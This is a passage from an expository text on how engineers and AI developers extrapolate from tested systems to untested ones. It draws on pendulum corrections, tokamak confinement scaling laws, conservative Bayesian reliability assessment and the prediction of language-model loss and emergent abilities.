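Multiplying the Shuttle's tolerances by 1.5 assumed that errors measured in one set of conditions were a guide to errors in another. Laymon (1989), in *Applying Idealized Scientific Theories to Engineering*, asks when engineers may make such an assumption. One of his examples is the pendulum, which scientists used to measure gravity. Air slows a pendulum slightly, so they had to calculate how often it would swing in a vacuum. The simplest correction accounts only for the air's buoyancy:

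N_v = N_a + N_a/[2(d − 1)],

where N_a is the number of swings a day in air, N_v is the number in a vacuum, and d is the density of the pendulum's weight divided by that of air. For a weight 7,000 times as dense as air and 86,400 swings a day, the correction is about 6 swings.

In 1832 Francis Baily published measurements at normal and very low air pressure. For spheres 1.5 inches across, the correction had to be 1.8 times as large, or about 11 swings in this example. The factor was smaller for larger spheres, so it could be extended to other sizes with some confidence. Baily found no simple pattern for cylinders, and each needed its own factor.

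George Airy explained the results by treating the pendulum as if some air stuck to it and added to its inertia. This was not literally true, but it let scientists extend Baily's corrections to pendulums with more than one weight. George Stokes later developed a theory of the air's viscosity and found that the correction also depended on how widely the pendulum swung. Baily's factors therefore applied only to swings similar to those he had measured, a limit he had not discovered in his experiments.

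Laymon describes several ways engineers deal with this problem. They can design a system that fits the assumptions of their calculations more closely, or change a successful design only a little at a time. They can also argue from theory that the error will not suddenly grow, but that argument requires the theory to include everything that matters.

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State went far beyond earlier designs. Its width was 1/72 of its span, compared with 1/14 to 1/47 for other long suspension bridges, and its stiffening girders were unusually shallow. One engineer who reviewed the plans in 1938 recommended a wider bridge, but other consultants saw no reason for concern. The designers had calculated the sideways push of winds well over 100 miles an hour but ignored the wind's vertical forces, which were small compared with the bridge's weight. In November 1940, those vertical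 forces set the roadway twisting in a wind of about 40 miles an hour until it collapsed.

Laymon distinguishes descriptions that approximate a relevant factor from descriptions that omit one. Engineers can often measure the error from an approximation and see how it changes with the design. But an omitted factor may have almost no effect in every earlier case and then dominate in the next. A reactor code's steady error across several test facilities is therefore good evidence only if the plant does not introduce a process that was absent or negligible in all of them.

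Engineers sometimes don't need to know the size of an error if they know its direction. For example, an ideal heat engine sets an upper limit on efficiency, because friction and every other departure from the ideal lower efficiency. Similarly, if every difference between a test facility and a plant made the facility run hotter, the facility's temperature would be an upper limit for the plant's. An unlisted difference that made the plant run hotter could make that limit wrong.

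### How much doubt remains

Suppose engineers are 95 per cent confident that the stand-in meets a safety limit, and 90 per cent confident that the target is no worse than the stand-in. If both beliefs are true, the target meets the limit. Let A and B stand for the two beliefs. The probability that both are true is at least

P(A) + P(B) − 1 = 0.95 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.85.

The engineers have 5 per cent doubt about A and 10 per cent about B. In the worst case, A and B are never false together, so the doubts add up to 15 per cent and only an 85 per cent probability of safety is guaranteed. The real probability could be higher. If A and B are independent, the probability that both hold is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5 per cent. The target might also be slightly worse than the stand-in and still meet the limit.

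More testing of the stand-in reduces only the first doubt. Suppose the limit is one failure in 1,000 uses, the uses are independent, and the engineers initially treat all failure rates as equally likely. About 3,000 uses without a failure would make them 95 per cent confident that the stand-in meets the limit. After 10,000, they would be more than 99.99 per cent confident, but the guarantee for the target would still be just under 90 per cent, and no amount of further testing of the stand-in could raise it above 90 per cent.

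To raise that ceiling, the engineers need evidence about the differences. Suppose they have listed ten and allow a 0.5 per cent chance that each makes the target worse, plus 5 per cent for differences they missed. These add up to 10 per cent, which gives the 90 per cent used above. Even if the engineers showed that all ten listed differences were harmless, the ceiling would rise only to 95 per cent. The allowance for missed differences is the hardest to estimate, because it must come from experience with other systems. Engineers can look at how often earlier projects of the same kind had serious surprises, as the Shuttle team did with earlier aircraft, but they must then judge whether the new project is similar enough.

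### Evidence from earlier versions

Reliability researchers face the same problem when a new version of safety-critical software replaces one with a long record of use. An ordinary Bayesian calculation starts with a probability for every possible failure rate, but assessors rarely have grounds for such detail. In conservative Bayesian inference, they state only the beliefs they can defend, such as 90 per cent confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. They then calculate the result using the least favourable probabilities that fit those beliefs.

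Suppose that the old version's record and the comparison between versions together justify 85 per cent confidence that the new version fails at most once in 10,000 uses. Safety requires at most one failure in 1,000. In the least favourable case, there is an 85 per cent chance that the failure rate is exactly 1 in 10,000 and a 15 per cent chance that it is just above 1 in 1,000. After *n* independent uses of the new version without a failure, the assessors' confidence that it meets the requirement is at least

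0.85 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.85 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.15 × 0.999ⁿ).

This is about 93 per cent after 1,000 uses and 99 per cent after 3,000. The earlier version's record makes a large difference. Without any prior confidence that the failure rate is low, the least favourable assumption would be that the new version's failure rate is certain to be just over the limit, and no number of successful uses would change that.

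The result also depends on the gap between the two failure rates. If safety required at most one failure in 10,000 uses, the guaranteed confidence would stay at 85 per cent, because the true rate might be only slightly above that limit and we could not use successful uses to tell such a rate from one at the limit.

These calculations use evidence from the new version, so they help only when people can run it for a while under conditions where a failure would be tolerable. Before then, assessors have only the 85 per cent, whether they are approving reactor software or setting a release threshold for an AI model from its predecessors' record. The old version's record doesn't show how likely the new one is to be worse, so they have to examine what changed between the versions and find out how often similar changes have caused new failures.

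## Projecting a trend fitted to smaller systems

When investigators can test a system at several sizes, they can fit a formula to the results and use it to predict the result at a size that nobody has built. They need several sizes because a test at one size cannot show how the result changes with size.

Suppose the company had tried the mathematical text on three models and measured gains of 14 points at 10 million parameters, 11 at 100 million and 8 at 1 billion. The gain falls by 3 points each time the model becomes ten times larger, so a straight line predicts 5 points at 10 billion and 2 at 100 billion. The company needs at least 5 points at 100 billion, so it would correctly decide not to buy the text. If it had tested only the 1-billion-parameter model, it would have wrongly decided to buy. However, the forecast assumes that the gain keeps falling at the same rate over another hundredfold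 increase in size, where the company has no measurements.

### Energy confinement in tokamaks

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have split into nuclei and electrons. If the plasma is hot and dense enough and keeps its heat for long enough, the nuclei fuse and release energy. The energy confinement time, τ, is the thermal energy in the plasma divided by the power needed to keep it hot. A plasma that holds 315 megajoules and needs 87 megawatts has a confinement time of about 3.6 seconds.

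ITER, an international tokamak under construction in France, will be much larger than the machines whose results its designers had to work from. *Energy confinement scaling and the extrapolation to ITER* (Cordey, 1997) explained that existing tokamaks could match most of ITER's dimensionless numbers, but not the size of the ions' orbits relative to the width of the plasma. Physicists could measure how confinement changed with that ratio inside one machine, but the American tokamak DIII-D could vary it by a factor of only 1.6, and reaching ITER's value required a factor of more than 7.

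The designers therefore relied mainly on a regression across many tokamaks. The best-known version, from 1998, is called IPB98(y,2):

τ = 0.0562 × I^0.93 × B^0.15 × n^0.41 × P^−0.69 × R^1.97 × κ^0.78 × ε^0.58 × M^0.19.

Here, I is the electric current in the plasma in millions of amperes, B is the magnetic field in teslas, and n is the density of electrons in units of 10¹⁹ per cubic metre. P is the power the plasma loses in megawatts, and R is the radius of the doughnut in metres. κ describes how tall the plasma's cross-section is relative to its width, ε is the cross-section's radius divided by R, and M is the average atomic mass of the fuel.

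Taking logarithms turns the formula into a sum, so physicists can find the exponents by ordinary linear regression. An exponent of 1.97 for R means that doubling R, with everything else unchanged, makes the confinement time about 3.9 times as long. In *First analysis of the updated ITPA global H-mode confinement database*, Verdoolaege, Kaye and colleagues give a predicted confinement time of 3.62 seconds for ITER's standard plan, which has a current of 15 million amperes, a radius of 6.2 metres and a power loss of 87 megawatts.

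That is three times the longest confinement time in the database, which is about 1.2 seconds according to *Elevating zero dimensional global scaling predictions to self-consistent theory-based simulations* (2023). Cordey found that an earlier, larger design of ITER lay about four standard deviations from the centre of the data in one important combination of variables.

### How uncertain the ITER prediction is

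*Advanced scenarios for ITER operation* gives the prediction a standard deviation of 14 per cent and a 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 28 per cent. Kardaun points out in *Uncertainties in the confinement time prediction for ITER* that such an interval holds only if the assumed formula is correct. The interval accounts for scatter in the measurements but not for the possibility that the true relation changes outside the measured range.

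Hammett, Dorland and Kotschenreuther (2003), in *Cross-Validation Estimates of Statistical Uncertainties in Empirical Tokamak Scalings*, tested the method by removing each tokamak from the data in turn, fitting the formula to the others and predicting the result for the one removed. Standard statistics implied a typical error of about 14 per cent. The actual error was about 30 per cent for JET, a large tokamak in Britain, and averaged 22 per cent over all nine tokamaks.

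The standard calculation was too optimistic because it treated measurements from the same machine as largely independent. If a tokamak confines heat unusually well for some reason missing from the formula, all its measurements are too high together. Hammett and colleagues estimated that the 1,310 measurements carried only about as much information as 46 to 49 independent ones. For a regression, the variance of the predicted average is roughly

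σ² = (s²/n)(1 + Λ²),

where s is the scatter around the fitted formula, n is the number of independent measurements and Λ is the target's distance from the centre of the data, in standard deviations, with all the variables combined. Suppose s is 14 per cent and Λ is 10. With 1,310 independent measurements σ would be about 4 per cent, but with 46 it is about 21 per cent. More measurements on the same machines would hardly reduce it.

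An error of this size could matter a great deal. Cordey reported that anywhere within the narrower error range his group had calculated, the larger ITER design would ignite, meaning that fusion would keep the plasma hot without outside heating. At the bottom of a wider range the group thought prudent, it would produce only five times as much fusion power as the heaters supplied.

### What an enlarged database changed

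Physicists have since added thousands of measurements, including many from JET and the German tokamak ASDEX Upgrade after both had replaced carbon walls with metal ones. The resulting regression, ITPA20, predicts 3.07 seconds for ITER, with an uncertainty of 0.46 seconds. *Confinement scaling with machine size* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists the fall in the exponent of R from 1.97 to 1.71 as one of the most notable changes. In a variant of ITPA20, the exponent fell to 1.19, so doubling the radius would make the confinement time only 2.3 times as long.

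The data do not determine this exponent well because large tokamaks also tend to run large currents. A regression can attribute more of the improvement to current and less to size and still fit the existing machines. When Hall and colleagues fitted the same formula to three successive versions of the database, the exponent fell from 1.7 to 1.4 and then to 1.3. They accept that the correlation between size and current makes the exponent unstable, but find that it cannot explain the whole decline. The formula explained at least 96 per cent of the variation each time, so the quality of the fit did not indicate that the size dependence would change.

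They then searched for the added measurements that had weakened the size dependence, and fitted those separately from the rest.

| Regression | Exponent of R | Prediction for ITER |
|---|---|---|
| IPB98(y,2) | 1.97 | 3.6 s |
| ITPA20 | 1.71 | 3.1 s |
| Hall and colleagues, measurements that weaken the size dependence | 0.56 | 1.9 s |
| Hall and colleagues, all other measurements | 1.7 | 3.8 s |

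A classifier trained to tell the two groups apart gave ITER an 84 per cent probability of belonging with the other measurements, which favours the prediction of 3.8 seconds. This support is weaker than it seems, because the classifier was only about 75 per cent accurate and the researchers chose the groups by their effect on the exponent. The high exponent in the remaining data therefore partly results from that choice.

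A method that does not depend on the same regression would provide better evidence. Luda, Angioni and colleagues (2025) simulated plasmas of different sizes in *Effect of the plasma size on pedestal and global confinement* and found a size dependence close to that of IPB98(y,2), but they note that such simulations have had only limited validation.

The wall material may also matter, and neither formula includes it. Sips (2018) reported that confinement in metal-walled machines with low heating power was only 80 to 90 per cent of the IPB98(y,2) prediction. These machines had also not reached the low particle collision rates expected in ITER, which will have metal walls. *The updated ITPA global H-mode confinement database* (Verdoolaege, Kaye and colleagues, 2021) called for data from more machines to investigate such "hidden variables".

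A more flexible formula does not solve the problem. In *Power-law-anchored residual learning for H-mode energy confinement time in tokamaks* (2026), Wang, Liu and colleagues trained several kinds of neural network on the same database, withholding regions such as the highest currents. The type of network that predicted best within the range of its training data became severely unstable in several of the withheld regions. It did better when they kept a simple power law like IPB98(y,2) and used the network to predict only the remaining error, but its success still depended on the direction of extrapolation.

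### Scaling laws for the loss of a language model

AI developers have an advantage over fusion physicists, because they can train many small models that differ only in size. The result they can project most reliably is pretraining loss. A widely used formula is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b,

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly. A/N^a is the additional loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the additional loss due to limited text. Developers estimate E, A, B, a and b from the small models.

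If a is 0.3, multiplying the number of parameters by ten halves the size-related loss. Compute is roughly proportional to N × D, the number of parameters times the amount of training text. If developers divide additional compute between the two so as to minimize loss, the reducible loss, L − E, is proportional to compute raised to the power −ab/(a + b), which is −0.15 when a and b are both 0.3.

A small error in the exponent has a larger effect the further the trend is projected. Suppose the reducible loss is 1.0 at the largest size tested, and the target will use 1,000 times as much compute. With an exponent of 0.15, the reducible loss falls to 1,000^−0.15, or 0.355. With 0.13, it falls only to 0.407, which is 15 per cent higher. Over a tenfold increase in compute, the difference would be about 5 per cent. If the developers assumed 0.15 but the correct exponent is 0.13, they would need about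 2,900 times the compute, instead of 1,000 times, to reach the loss they expected.

An error in E can be even harder to notice. Suppose one team's small models suggest an irreducible loss of 1.7 and another's suggest 1.5, with the other values adjusted so that both curves fit. If C is compute relative to the smallest model, the two curves might be

L = 1.7 + 1.0/C^0.15 and L = 1.5 + 1.2/C^0.12.

| Compute relative to the smallest model | Loss if E is 1.7 | Loss if E is 1.5 |
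|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.700 | 2.700 |
| 10 | 2.408 | 2.410 |
| 1,000 | 2.055 | 2.024 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.826 | 1.729 |

Ordinary variation between training runs could easily hide a difference of 0.002, so tests over the first tenfold increase would not show which curve is right.

### The record of loss predictions

In 2023 OpenAI reported that, shortly after it began training GPT-4, then its leading model, it had predicted the model's final loss from models that used at most one ten-thousandth of the compute. Outsiders could not check the prediction because OpenAI did not publish GPT-4's size or training data. The Chinese company DeepSeek later predicted the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with about one-thousandth of the compute, and König and colleagues describe the prediction as accurate. These cases show that long projections of loss can succeed, but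 not how often, since companies have more reason to publish a successful forecast than a failed one.

The two most influential studies of scaling laws differed on how to use additional compute. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should increase a model's parameters much faster than its training text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow at the same rate, so that a developer with 100 times the compute would use ten times the parameters and ten times the text. Developers who had followed the earlier advice had trained large models on too little text.

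Lourie and colleagues cite later work that traced the disagreement to choices that affect small models most. The studies differed in whether they counted the embedding layer's parameters, which make up a larger share of a small model. They also differed in whether they tuned their settings separately for each model size, and in how long they spent on warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate gradually rises. A warm-up of fixed length takes up more of a short run. Each choice can shift the results for small models relative to large ones, which changes the slope of the fitted trend and therefore the advice for a much larger model.

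### Why poor tuning hides the trend

Other researchers had found that scaling laws fitted to models below about 100 million parameters were unreliable. Lourie and colleagues investigated whether small models follow no scaling law or whether researchers had tuned them badly. They fitted the formula to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, validated it on models with 67 million to 134 million, and kept models with 268 million for the final test.

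The researchers could see no scaling law when they tried only 4 random combinations of settings at each model size. With 16, the trend was too noisy to estimate reliably. With 64, it was clear but predicted larger models poorly, and with 256 it predicted them accurately. Other choices mattered less. For example, the researchers got a reasonable law with each of six ways of counting parameters.

The law describes the best loss that a model of each size can reach, and a short search may not come close to it. Only 7.9 per cent of random settings came close to the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have about a 28 per cent chance of including a good setting for the smaller model and a 73 per cent chance for the larger one. With 16 tries, the chances rise to about 73 per cent and over 99 per cent. With 256, success is almost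 certain for both.

Poor tuning therefore adds noise and also tends to make the forecast for a large model too optimistic, because the smallest models perform worse than they could and the loss seems to fall too steeply with size. Small models take little compute to tune, however. If training text grows in proportion to parameters, one training run with 1 billion parameters uses about as much compute as 65,000 runs with 4 million.

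Lourie and colleagues still advise against choosing a design only by projecting its loss to much larger sizes. They fitted the law several times, each time to a separate sample of 128 runs at each of four small sizes. The curves agreed near the data but spread apart at larger sizes, mainly because the estimates of E varied. They recommend also checking whether the model is becoming easier to tune as it grows, and giving most weight to comparisons near the sizes tested.

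They followed this advice when they compared placing the stabilising layers before each main processing step (pre-norm) with placing them after it (post-norm). When they estimated a separate E for each design, the fitted curves showed post-norm overtaking pre-norm at sizes larger than any they had tested. When they assumed the same E for both, pre-norm stayed ahead. They favoured pre-norm because it scaled better within the tested range and was easier to tune. Most developers had already made the same choice, although the researchers knew this in advance.

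### A scaling law as a claim of external validity

König and colleagues propose a framework that helps distinguish the problems that using more small models can solve from those it cannot. The framework covers internal, external and construct validity, as well as statistical validity, which is whether an estimate would stay about the same if the researchers repeated the experiment.

A developer can improve statistical validity by training more small models, as Lourie and colleagues did. Controlled experiments provide internal validity, because the developer changes one part of the recipe and keeps the rest the same. Construct validity depends on what the developer measures. If the developer wants to know how well the model will solve mathematical problems, loss is only a proxy.

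External validity is the main weakness of small-model experiments. König and colleagues observe that researchers who say there is a scaling law are usually claiming that their results hold at larger sizes. More small experiments cannot establish that claim, because a formula can fit the tested models perfectly and still fail just beyond the largest one, as in the "grue" puzzle.

König and colleagues also distinguish a change of scale from other changes in how a model is made. They cite several studies that found that scaling laws for model size and amount of text hold only while the composition of the training data stays the same. A company that fits a loss curve to models trained on its old data therefore cannot assume the curve will still apply after it adds a large amount of mathematical text.

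Researchers who cannot train their own models often compare models that others have published. König and colleagues call this the observational approach, and it weakens internal validity. For example, newer models need less compute to reach a given benchmark score. Better designs could explain this, but developers have also increasingly chosen training data that resemble the benchmarks, and comparing models by release date cannot separate the two causes.

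The tokamak regression has the same weakness. Nobody built a series of tokamaks that differed only in size, and the largest machines also differ from smaller ones in current, heating and walls. The trend across machines can therefore differ from the trend within a single machine. IPB98(y,2) gives density an exponent of 0.41, but when Verdoolaege and colleagues fitted data separately for several of the machines most like ITER, they found exponents of about 0.1 or less.

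A third approach makes several comparisons within a single large training run. For example, researchers might compare how well the model predicts documents that were in its training data with how well it predicts similar documents that were not. This avoids extrapolating from smaller models, but training on one document can change the model's performance on another, so the comparisons are not fully independent. The approach also cannot help a developer who has not yet trained a large model.

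### Checking the prediction on a held-out scale

The most direct evidence for external validity comes from a held-out scale, a larger system left out of the fit. Investigators fit the formula to the smaller systems, record a prediction for the larger one, and then build or test it. Hammett and colleagues did something similar when they predicted JET from the other tokamaks. The check works only if its result does not influence the formula. An investigator who tries several formulas and keeps the one that best predicts the larger system has in effect included that system in the fit. To avoid this, Lourie and colleagues used separate sizes for validation and the final test.

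A failed check shows that the formula is wrong before anyone pays for the target. A successful check rules out formulas that would have broken down by that size, but several formulas may pass and still disagree about a larger system. Lourie and colleagues compared pre-norm and post-norm by fitting curves to models with 4 million and 34 million parameters and checking them at 134 million. The versions with a shared E and with separate ones did about equally well but gave opposite answers about which design would be better in the end.

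A projection can also pass a check at one size and fail just beyond it because the system starts to behave differently. Wang and colleagues describe an example from ST40, a small tokamak in Britain. Up to a magnetic field of 0.8 teslas, the confinement time rose roughly as the field to the power 2.3, so doubling the field made it almost five times as long. Above 0.8 teslas, it hardly rose. A power law fitted to results below 0.6 teslas would have passed a check at 0.8 teslas and failed at the next step up. The same can happen with AI models if an ability appears only above a certain size.

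A successful check therefore gives less support to the next prediction if that prediction extrapolates much further than the check did, or if other things change as well. The final test by Lourie and colleagues covered an eightfold increase in parameters and, with text growing in proportion, about a 60-fold increase in compute. That is good evidence for another step of similar size with the same data and design, but much weaker evidence for the company's planned increase of 100 times in parameters and 10,000 times in compute. A formula deserves more trust if it has passed many checks over a wide range, and formulas for loss have a better record of doing so than formulas for most other outcomes.

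The company could train a 10-billion-parameter model as a check. With a tenth of the final amount of text, this would take about 1 per cent of the compute of the full run. Suppose the mathematical text raises the smaller model's score by 5 points, as the straight line predicted. If the gain keeps falling with size, the 100-billion-parameter model will gain 2 points and the company should not buy the text. If the gain levels off at 5, the purchase is just worthwhile. The 5-point result is consistent with both possibilities, so the company still has to decide which is more likely.

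## Predicting task scores and abilities that small models lack

Developers can often predict a large model's loss from smaller models, but they usually care more about how many problems the model will solve. Task scores may not rise smoothly even when loss falls smoothly.

Suppose a mathematics problem takes 20 steps and earns a mark only if all 20 are right. A model that gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, solves the problem with probability p²⁰. Its loss on each step is −ln p. Suppose also that this loss halves each time compute grows tenfold.

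| Compute relative to the smallest model | Loss per step | Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.00001% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 82% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 37% |
| 100,000 | 0.025 | 98% | 61% |

On a test of 1,000 such problems, the two smallest models would probably both score zero. A developer who saw only those scores would have no reason to expect the largest model to solve most of the problems.

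Loss is also an average over a lot of text, most of which has little to do with any one task. Two models can have the same average loss but make their errors in different parts of the text, as Hu, Pan and colleagues point out in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026). In a multiple-choice test, the score also depends on the probabilities the model gives to the wrong answers. If training raises the probability of the right answer from 2 to 4 per cent and that of a wrong answer from 3 to 5 per cent, the loss on the right answer falls but the model still chooses the wrong one.

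### Three ways to predict a score

The most common method has two stages. Developers first predict an intermediate measure from compute, such as the loss on the correct answers, and then predict accuracy from that measure. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, use a loss law for the first stage and an S-shaped curve for the second, which can be written as

accuracy = b + a/(1 + e^(k(L − L₀))).

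Here L is the predicted loss, b is the score from guessing, a + b is the curve's maximum score, L₀ is the loss at which the score is halfway between b and a + b, and k sets the curve's steepness. Where the curve is steep, a small error in the loss predicted by the first stage causes a large error in the score predicted by the second. If a is 0.75 and k is 10, an error of 0.05 in the loss near L₀ changes the predicted accuracy by about 9 percentage points.

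In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) used the two-stage method to predict the scores of a model with 13 billion parameters from models with about 1 billion or fewer. The prediction was off by 4.3 per cent of the true score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects, but by 38.6 per cent on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems.

Researchers at Apple proposed skipping the intermediate measure. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fit accuracy directly to compute with the formula

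−log Q = A/C^α,

where Q is accuracy, C is training compute, and A and α are constants estimated separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests they first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. The 20-step problem follows this formula exactly, because −ln Q is 20 times the loss per step. It falls from 2 to 1 between 1,000 and 10,000 units of compute, so a developer would correctly predict 0.5, or 61 per cent, at 100,000. Krajewski and colleagues offer no such derivation for real benchmarks and present the formula as an empirical finding.

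They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the formula to the smaller training runs, and checked it on runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across twelve benchmarks, the predictions were off by 2 percentage points on average. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K. In a separate comparison, the direct formula had an average error of about 2 per cent of the true score, against more than 6 per cent for two versions of the two-stage method. A more flexible direct formula, with a bend in it, fitted the smaller runs most closely but predicted the larger ones slightly less well.

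In their main test, Krajewski and colleagues kept the training data and the number of tokens per parameter fixed. They left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, because small differences near chance are mostly noise. They report that the formula extrapolates reliably only above a minimum amount of compute, which differs between tasks. Models trained only on C4, a large collection of web pages, stayed at chance on code and mathematics.

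Hu and colleagues replaced the formula with a small neural network. They trained it on records from 144 training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters, and it learned how scores on 66 tasks tend to develop. It uses a model's scores from the first 20 per cent of a new training run, along with the probabilities the model assigns to individual pieces of text, to predict the scores for the remaining 80 per cent.

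The predictions had a mean absolute error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped curve fitted to each task, even though the researchers gave the curve the true later loss instead of a predicted one. The tests included models with up to 12 billion parameters and one with a different architecture. About 90 per cent of the improvement came from learning from past scores, and the rest from the probabilities of individual pieces of text.

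This method forecasts the rest of a run that has already begun, so the company cannot use it to decide whether to start training its 100-billion-parameter model. The company would have to pay for a fifth of the run before getting a forecast, although it could then stop if the predicted results were poor.

### How often scores follow a simple trend

The success of these methods depends heavily on the task. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Samir Gadre and colleagues. Only 18 of them, or 39 per cent, improved predictably as loss fell. The others showed five different patterns:

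- inverse scaling, in which better models by loss did worse on the task
- nonmonotonic scaling, in which the score changed direction
- noisy scaling, in which the score improved but varied widely around the trend
- trendless scaling, in which the score showed no clear relation to loss
- breakthrough scaling, in which the score stayed low and then rose sharply

The trend could also depend on which text the researchers used to measure loss. Models trained on different data must be compared on a common text, and there is no obvious choice. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation, models trained on a collection called RedPajama appeared to improve sooner than models trained on C4 when the common text came from C4. When the common text was computer code, the order reversed, even though the models and their CoQA scores were the same.

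Small differences in set-up mattered too. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in Gadre's experiments but followed a clean trend in Magnusson's. The two groups used different numbers of answer choices, among other differences. Magnusson's models showed no trend on BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, because their losses covered too narrow a range. The trend was easier to see in Gadre's models, which covered a wider range.

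The 39 per cent figure is therefore specific to one collection of tasks and models. Krajewski and colleagues got better results with twelve popular benchmarks, a single training recipe, a wide range of compute and no models that scored close to chance. A company that works under similar conditions has more reason to trust its forecast, but it still has to check that its task follows a trend.

### Equal loss and similar ability

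Despite these irregularities, loss is closely related to ability when the training data stay the same. Lourie and colleagues cite three earlier studies which found that models with the same pretraining loss tend to get similar task scores, even if one has more parameters and the other was trained on more text. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, saw this in the openly available OpenLLaMA models. Checkpoints with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters had similar scores on MMLU and GSM8K when their losses were equal, both before and after fine-tuning.

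This finding is compatible with the 39 per cent result. In the 20-step example, the score depends only on loss, so any model with a loss of 0.1 per step solves 14 per cent of the problems, whatever its size. But a developer whose models all have losses above 0.4 still cannot see the rise in scores that occurs at lower losses.

The relationship between loss and task scores can change when the training data change. Snell and colleagues compared two versions of OpenLLaMA that differed only in their training text. They measured both versions' loss on the same web text and found that the second began to improve on MMLU at a higher loss than the first. The company may therefore need a new curve relating loss to mathematics scores once it adds the mathematical text.

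### Abilities that appear suddenly

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent abilities" for abilities that are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. On some tasks, models performed no better than chance until they reached a certain scale, and then improved quickly. If this is common, a developer can test many small models and still have no warning of what a larger one can do.

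Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the sudden rise came from how researchers scored the tasks. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for an answer that is nearly right, so accuracy can jump while the probability of getting each step right rises smoothly, as in the 20-step example. They argued that a measure that gives partial credit would show gradual improvement.

The reply explains some reported cases but not all of them, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). Researchers have since found sharp changes in continuous measures, in the loss on individual examples, and inside models. For instance, Snell and colleagues found that even the probability of the correct answer on MMLU and CommonsenseQA stayed flat before it began to rise.

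Barez and colleagues also describe a 2022 experiment by Catherine Olsson and colleagues on in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text in a prompt to predict later text better. Olsson's team measured it by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a passage with the loss at the 50th. This measure changed abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, while the overall loss showed only a small bump. During that period the models developed induction heads, components that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and predict that the same text will follow again. Because the measure has no pass mark, the abrupt change could not have been an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring, although it happened during training and not between models of different sizes.

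A score can still change suddenly without any sudden change inside the model. In another experiment the survey describes, many components developed gradually, but their combined effect rose sharply.

Even where the scoring causes the jump, it may be the right scoring for the decision, because a program that is nearly correct may not run. A smoother measure can show that small models are making progress, but the developer still has to work out when that progress will lead to working programs.

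### Forecasting an ability by fine-tuning

A model below the threshold gives no direct evidence of where the threshold lies. If five small models all score 25 per cent on a four-choice test, the next model might improve, or no larger model ever will. Testing the same models on more questions would measure their accuracy more precisely but would not help decide between these possibilities.

Snell and colleagues got round this by fine-tuning the small models on the task, which makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. The more examples they used, the weaker the model could be. They represented a model's score as

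score = B + A × max(E − L, 0),

where B is the score from guessing, L is the pretraining loss, E is the loss at which the model begins to improve, and A is how quickly it improves after that. Their method then has three steps.

1. Take checkpoints from the training of a small model and fine-tune each on several different amounts of task data.
2. Fit a formula for how E changes with the number of examples D. They used E = k(log D)^α + c, where k, α and c are constants.
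3. Extend the formula down to the handful of examples that a user might put in a prompt. This gives the loss at which a model should show the ability without fine-tuning.

Suppose the small model begins to improve at a loss of 2.2 after fine-tuning on 8,000 examples, but only at 2.0 after fine-tuning on 500. With a handful of examples, the threshold should be even lower, and the formula estimates by how much. A loss law can then convert that threshold into a model size or an amount of compute.

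Snell and colleagues fitted the formula to 3-billion-parameter checkpoints and checked it against 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On all four benchmarks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then removed the more advanced checkpoints to see how early they could have forecast successfully.

| Benchmark | Task | Compute of the earliest model with the ability, relative to the best model used in the forecast |
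|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Judging whether sentences are grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

A tolerance of 0.1 in loss can correspond to a large difference in model size. In a further experiment, the researchers forecast when models in Meta's LLaMA 2 family would begin to solve problems from APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, solved only 0.16 per cent of them. The forecast threshold was a loss about 0.15 lower than that model's, which corresponded to a model with about 325 billion parameters and a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. No larger LLaMA 2 model exists to check the forecast.

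The researchers also knew that the larger OpenLLaMA models had acquired all four abilities, and they compared alternative formulas on the same benchmarks. The results are therefore weaker evidence than a forecast made before anyone had trained the larger models. The method assumes that the pattern seen with hundreds or thousands of fine-tuning examples continues down to a few. It may work less well for abilities that combine many skills, since fine-tuning on one task may not teach them all.

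Fine-tuning's lead of 4 times the compute is short compared with how far ahead developers have predicted abilities that small models already show. In 2023 OpenAI reported predicting GPT-4's results on a set of programming problems from models that had used at most one-thousandth of the compute. If a company's large model will use 10,000 times the compute of its small one, fine-tuning the small one would give little help in predicting an ability that appears only near the final size.

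### Predicting which design will win

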